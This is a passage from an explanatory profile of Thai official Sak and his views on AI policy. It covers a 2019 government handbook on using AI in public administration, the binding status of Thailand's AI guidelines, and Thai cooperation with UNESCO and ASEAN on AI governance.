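The timing best fits a third explanation, that he was reporting government policy. In November 2024 he described the government as "very, very positive" about foreign technology companies. The prime minister then announced a law, ETDA held its consultation, and Sak said Thailand needed a law while the agency was preparing to send one to the Cabinet. As an adviser to the agency drafting the bill, he could hardly have called it unnecessary. His estimate of four or five years fits this explanation less well, because he offered it as his own guess and, according to MLex, no senior official with direct knowledge had given such a definite figure before.

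Government policy therefore explains the timing of his new answer better than a private change of mind does. The 2025 principles are more flexible, which may be why he could support a law without contradicting himself, but he has not said so.

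## What has he said about AI in government and about cooperation within ASEAN?

Before he worked on AI, Sak spent years persuading Thai public bodies to share networks, software and data. Most of his own statements about government date from that time. The longest known text on AI in government under his name is a 2019 handbook, which he edited but did not write. He has made fewer remarks about ASEAN, almost all of them in late 2024.

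### Digital government before AI

Koh (2017), in *Origins, Strategies and Developments of the Electronic Government Agency (EGA), Thailand*, interviewed Sak about the agency he then headed. Sak said the aim was "an open and connected government" that would be more transparent and efficient. Openness meant publishing data, and connection meant sharing systems. By January 2017, more than a hundred agencies had put 893 datasets on a national website, and another site let people see how the state spent their taxes. By September 2015, the EGA's secure network linked 3,352 agencies, and 750 government systems ran on its cloud service. These are the EGA's own figures, and they don't measure whether the connections improved services.

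The main benefit for the public was supposed to be less paperwork. In the second part of the interview, OpenGov Asia's *The Role of the Electronic Government Agency (EGA) in the Smart Thailand* (2017), Sak said the EGA was working with three ministries to let people use some services with only an identity card. The agency also installed kiosks for people who could not afford a smartphone. His slides *Digital Government and Digital Public Services* (2017) present a 20-year national plan whose second phase was inclusion.

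Sak thought officials' habits were harder to change than their equipment. He told TCC Technology in 2016 that digital government had to change people's mindset as well as replace paper documents, and a year later he called culture and ways of working his most significant challenge. He also needed the consent of other agencies. He said getting it could slow things down, but agencies that agreed would cooperate wholeheartedly, which might be "better than only exercising authority to force them".

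He was also cautious about new technology. Before replacing an existing system, he wanted to know whether the law allowed the change, whether it was worth the cost, what it would improve, whether the new system would work with existing ones, and whether it would last and suit Thai culture. He was talking about open-source software and blockchain, not AI, but the DGA later gave agencies similar advice about AI.

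### Three kinds of use

The DGA published *AI for Government Administration and Services* in Thai in November 2019, with a first printing of 300 copies. Preechapol Chusri, Jeerana Noimanee and Kasem Phansin wrote it, and Sak was executive editor. The credit suggests that he was still at the DGA then, although it gives no job title. He presumably approved the contents, but he may not have agreed with every recommendation.

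The DGA wanted to encourage agencies to use AI, and sorted their work into public services, internal management and tasks specific to one agency's mission.

The Thai example of a public service is a permit to move industrial waste out of a factory. The Department of Industrial Works and the Federation of Thai Industries developed a system that issues the permit in three minutes. The company applies online, and the software checks every item in the application against the department's data. The software, rather than an official, then decides under set conditions. The DGA reports the speed but not the error rate, which matters more if the waste is dangerous.

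Internal management covers routine office work such as payments, supplies and room bookings. The DGA had no Thai example and used foreign ones, including a Chinese system that looks for corruption by combining data on officials' work, lifestyles, families and friends. It had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, but people in many areas wanted to shut it down because of the pressure it created. The DGA's table of possible tools lists stock control and document filing alongside much more intrusive software that detects employees' emotions, including depression, or predicts who will resign.

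As an example of AI for work specific to an agency's mission, the DGA described a system at Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok that screens for diabetic eye disease. It was 97% accurate, compared with 74% for the specialists who normally do the screening. The DGA warned that this was an experiment on stored data and that staff might have to recalibrate the system in real use. The overall accuracy doesn't show how many sick patients the system missed.

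A more troubling example in this group is a camera system that Thai police and a university were developing for gold shops. The system would pick out people likely to commit a robbery and help officers respond within eight minutes, but it might pick out someone who had done nothing wrong.

### Does the task need AI?

The DGA told agencies that AI does not solve every problem and gave them a three-step test, which draws on a framework from the consultancy Deloitte.

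1. The agency examines its current problem. It maps how the work is done, lists its data, reviews its staffing and considers outside opportunities and threats.
2. It asks whether AI could do the work. Signs that it could are that the task needs only low or moderate skill, involves large amounts of data, or follows clear rules.
3. It asks whether AI would be worth having, either because it would save money and skilled staff's time, or because the agency could not keep up without it.

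Factory permits fit these criteria well because the task follows set conditions and the department has past applications from which the software can learn. Faster decisions also help companies. Eye screening needs far more skill, but the DGA still considers diagnosis suitable because there is a lot of data and a shortage of experts. The questions in the second step are therefore prompts for discussion, and a task does not have to satisfy all of them.

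The test can also lead an agency to reject AI. If workers already do a job well at low cost, the DGA said, a large investment might bring only a small improvement. Sak made much the same point in 2017, when he said the state might not need to replace infrastructure that still worked.

An agency that goes ahead should start with a small pilot and measure something specific, such as time per case, cost or accuracy, rather than a vague goal like "better services". The DGA also suggested terms for working with private companies. The company should keep records of how it designed the system, disclose any defects it finds, and agree not to sue agencies or outsiders who test the system for its effects on people. The agency should accept liability for harm caused by errors in its data. These terms would be useful in the procurement guideline, which Sak still described as unfinished in late 2024.

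### Five cautions

The DGA's ethical advice covers five problems:

- Bias. Agencies should check training data for characteristics such as age, sex and race, monitor the system's decisions and give people a way to complain. Amazon's recruitment software, for example, marked women down because it had learned from ten years of applications that came mostly from men.
- Explanation. People have a right to know why a machine made a decision that affects them, so an agency should be able to trace the reasons.
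- Human control. People should supervise the system, and agencies should take account of the consent of those it affects. One of the DGA's own examples shows how supervision can fail. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car detected a pedestrian six seconds before it killed her, but its operator was doing something else.
- Jobs. Agencies should train their staff and assure them that AI is there to help them, not replace them. That assurance is hard to reconcile with the DGA's list of benefits, which includes needing fewer government workers.
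- Security and privacy. Agencies should train staff in security, check their equipment and use people's data only for the project's purpose.

The DGA read the Personal Data Protection Act of 2019 as allowing agencies to use personal data without consent for public purposes within their mission, with stricter rules for sensitive information such as race or political opinions. But its advice on human control asked agencies to treat consent as important. An agency could ignore that advice and still comply with the law as the DGA read it.

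### What the DGA wanted from the government

The DGA also made recommendations to the government in four areas: governance, data, skills and partnerships.

The DGA's handbook proposed national AI principles, drawn up with the public, companies and academics. Thailand had no official principles in 2019, and the Cabinet approved the six in the *Thailand AI Ethics Guideline* in 2021. The handbook's proposals on safety, transparency and human choice resemble those six, but such ideas were already common internationally, so the resemblance doesn't show that the handbook influenced the guideline.

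It also called on the government to review existing laws. Under the Civil and Commercial Code, for instance, whoever controls a vehicle is responsible for the damage it causes. The person in a self-driving car would have to prove their innocence even if the car had failed and they were a victim themselves.

The DGA went further and called legal mechanisms necessary for AI's long-term growth. Five years before Sak warned the Bangkok Post about overregulation, he had edited a book that said law would eventually play a part. This modestly supports the view that his later statements about an AI law differed over timing rather than showing a change of mind, though he may not have written the sentence about legal mechanisms.

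The DGA wanted agencies to keep good digital records, share them safely and publish the most useful ones. It also wanted its data management framework to become compulsory for government bodies. To build skills, it proposed training for officials at every level and more scholarships. For partnerships, it proposed support for start-ups and for research, including on the ethics of AI.

### When do the AI rules bind public agencies?

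The Bangkok Post reported in late 2024 that all government agencies would have to follow Thailand's AI guidelines from 2025. The statement comes close to remarks by Sak, but the newspaper does not attribute it to him.

The guidelines did not become binding on that schedule. Another Bangkok Post report from late 2024 said ETDA had not yet presented the Guideline for Executives to the Cabinet and the government still planned to seek approval for a framework covering public agencies. In mid-2026, Chaichana, ETDA's executive director, still described approval as pending. "Once approved, it will transition from a voluntary guideline to a mandatory framework," he said, according to GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies*.

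The newspaper most likely reported a plan as if it were a decision. It may also have confused two documents, because it said the government had already approved the guidelines, when the government had approved the ethics principles but not the Guideline for Executives. ETDA hoped to begin enforcing the rules within months of its June 2026 announcement, so they may have since become binding, but this is unconfirmed. The rules are separate from the draft AI Act.

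Sak is not known to have said whether the rules should be compulsory. In 2017 he preferred persuasion, but the EGA was then asking agencies to use shared systems that would save them money. AI governance takes up an agency's time and may benefit mainly the people its decisions affect, so persuasion is likely to work less well. The 2024 readiness survey found that few organisations had built AI ethics into their operations, which is another reason for compulsion. Even so, an agency could set up a council in name only and change little. Training may matter as much as the legal status of the rules. ETDA plans to expand a training programme, which began with 40 trainers, to reach 3,000 executives by 2027.

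### A training centre with UNESCO

Sak made his clearest proposal for the region at the seminar in late 2024, when he said Thailand wanted to work with UNESCO to set up an AI training centre to help developing countries in the region adopt AI sustainably.

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI inspired Thailand's guidelines, and Sak told the Bangkok Post that organisations needed a framework in line with UNESCO's. Thailand also worked with UNESCO on the agency's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which helps governments judge how prepared their countries are to use AI ethically. ETDA's separate readiness survey measures individual organisations.

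The training centre has only partly come about. In June 2025, a Thai government statement presented the AIGPC, the planned successor to the AIGC, as a cornerstone of ethical AI governance for the region. ETDA announced the transition a year later. GovInsider reported that ETDA also planned a class on AI strategy and governance in Bangkok in July 2026, with participants from ten countries. This is close to what Sak had described, but the AIGPC belongs to ETDA, and its bid for UNESCO recognition is still undecided.

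ETDA has also used UNESCO's methods in Thai schools. After a student used generative AI to alter a classmate's picture and circulated it, ETDA trained 100 secondary school teachers in AI ethics. It also developed a guide for schools from UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, and brought teachers, parents and students together to identify the risks. Other countries could probably adapt a guide like this more easily than a general statement of principles.

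### The 2025 forum in Bangkok

Bangkok hosted UNESCO's third Global Forum on the Ethics of AI from 24 to 27 June 2025, the first in Asia and the Pacific. Three Thai ministries (digital affairs, higher education, and education) co-hosted it with UNESCO. Sak had told Yoo about the plan in November 2024, about a month before he expected the official announcement.

Prasert Jantararuangtong, then deputy prime minister and digital minister, wanted the event to help Thailand become a regional leader and turn discussion into governance that works in practice. He also said that Thailand was not developing AI "to compete without conscience". The minister's statements go further than Sak's more practical proposal to train people from neighbouring countries.

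Hosting a conference shows that Thailand can bring people together, but it is weaker evidence that other governments follow its advice. The same is true of ETDA's own AI Governance Week in 2026, which had 77 speakers from 53 Thai and foreign organisations, according to the ThaiPR.NET release.

### Working with the United States, China, Korea and Japan

In the interview with Yoo, Sak described Thailand as a bridge that could connect richer countries with poorer ones, and countries closer to the United States with those closer to China, because it lies roughly in the middle of East Asia and near the middle of the global income range. He named the United States, China, Korea and Japan as partners and added, "We don't discriminate."

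This fits Thailand's economic interests, because choosing a side could have put some of the foreign investment in its data centres at risk. But being a bridge between the United States and China requires more than accepting partners from both, and Sak gave no example of Thailand settling a disagreement between them over AI or getting them to accept a common rule.

He also welcomed China and ASEAN's October 2024 joint statement on building a sustainable and inclusive digital ecosystem, and said Thailand would make active use of it. In Yoo's account of the conversation, he did not explain how, so the remark is better evidence of goodwill than of a policy.

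The cooperation with Korea is more concrete. While he was in Gwangju for a conference, Sak signed an agreement with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Cluster Agency (AICA), a government-backed body that develops South Korea's AI industry. The agreement was meant to increase exchanges between the two countries, but it is less clear what those exchanges have produced since.

### Sak and ASEAN's own bodies

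Sak's only known role in an organisation with ASEAN in its name was at the ASEAN CIO Association, where he led on digital transformation as an adviser. A CIO, or chief information officer, is the executive in charge of an organisation's technology. His profile from the Center for Excellence in Government Cybersecurity Risk Management and Resilience lists the role without dates or a description of his work there.

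Governments coordinate AI policy through other channels. In February 2024 ASEAN's digital ministers launched the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. Singapore led the preparation of this voluntary guide, which uses the same three levels of human involvement as Thailand's Guideline for Executives. Thailand published its guideline in 2023, before the ASEAN guide came out, and both probably took the levels from Singapore's earlier national framework. The common terms help companies that work in several ASEAN countries, although each government can still set different legal duties.

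The ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI), chaired by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), followed in March 2024. In January 2025 ministers expanded its role to coordinating ASEAN's work on AI, and it issued a generative AI supplement to the guide, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. No known source lists Sak as a member, but IMDA's account doesn't name individual members, so he could still have taken part.

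A training centre in Bangkok would add to training that the WG-AI already provides. The WG-AI runs workshops, works with UNESCO and, in September 2025, held a course for policy leaders in Singapore with Google and the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. The Bangkok centre could still be useful if it offered what a short course for senior officials does not, such as help with checking a particular hospital's or school's AI system.

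Sak has made no known comment on the ASEAN AI Safety Network, the region's newest initiative in this field, which Malaysia leads. On 26 October 2025, four months after his last dated statement on AI, ASEAN's leaders endorsed a declaration creating the network. It is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help countries develop safeguards. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes it as voluntary and non-binding. The declaration left ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it.
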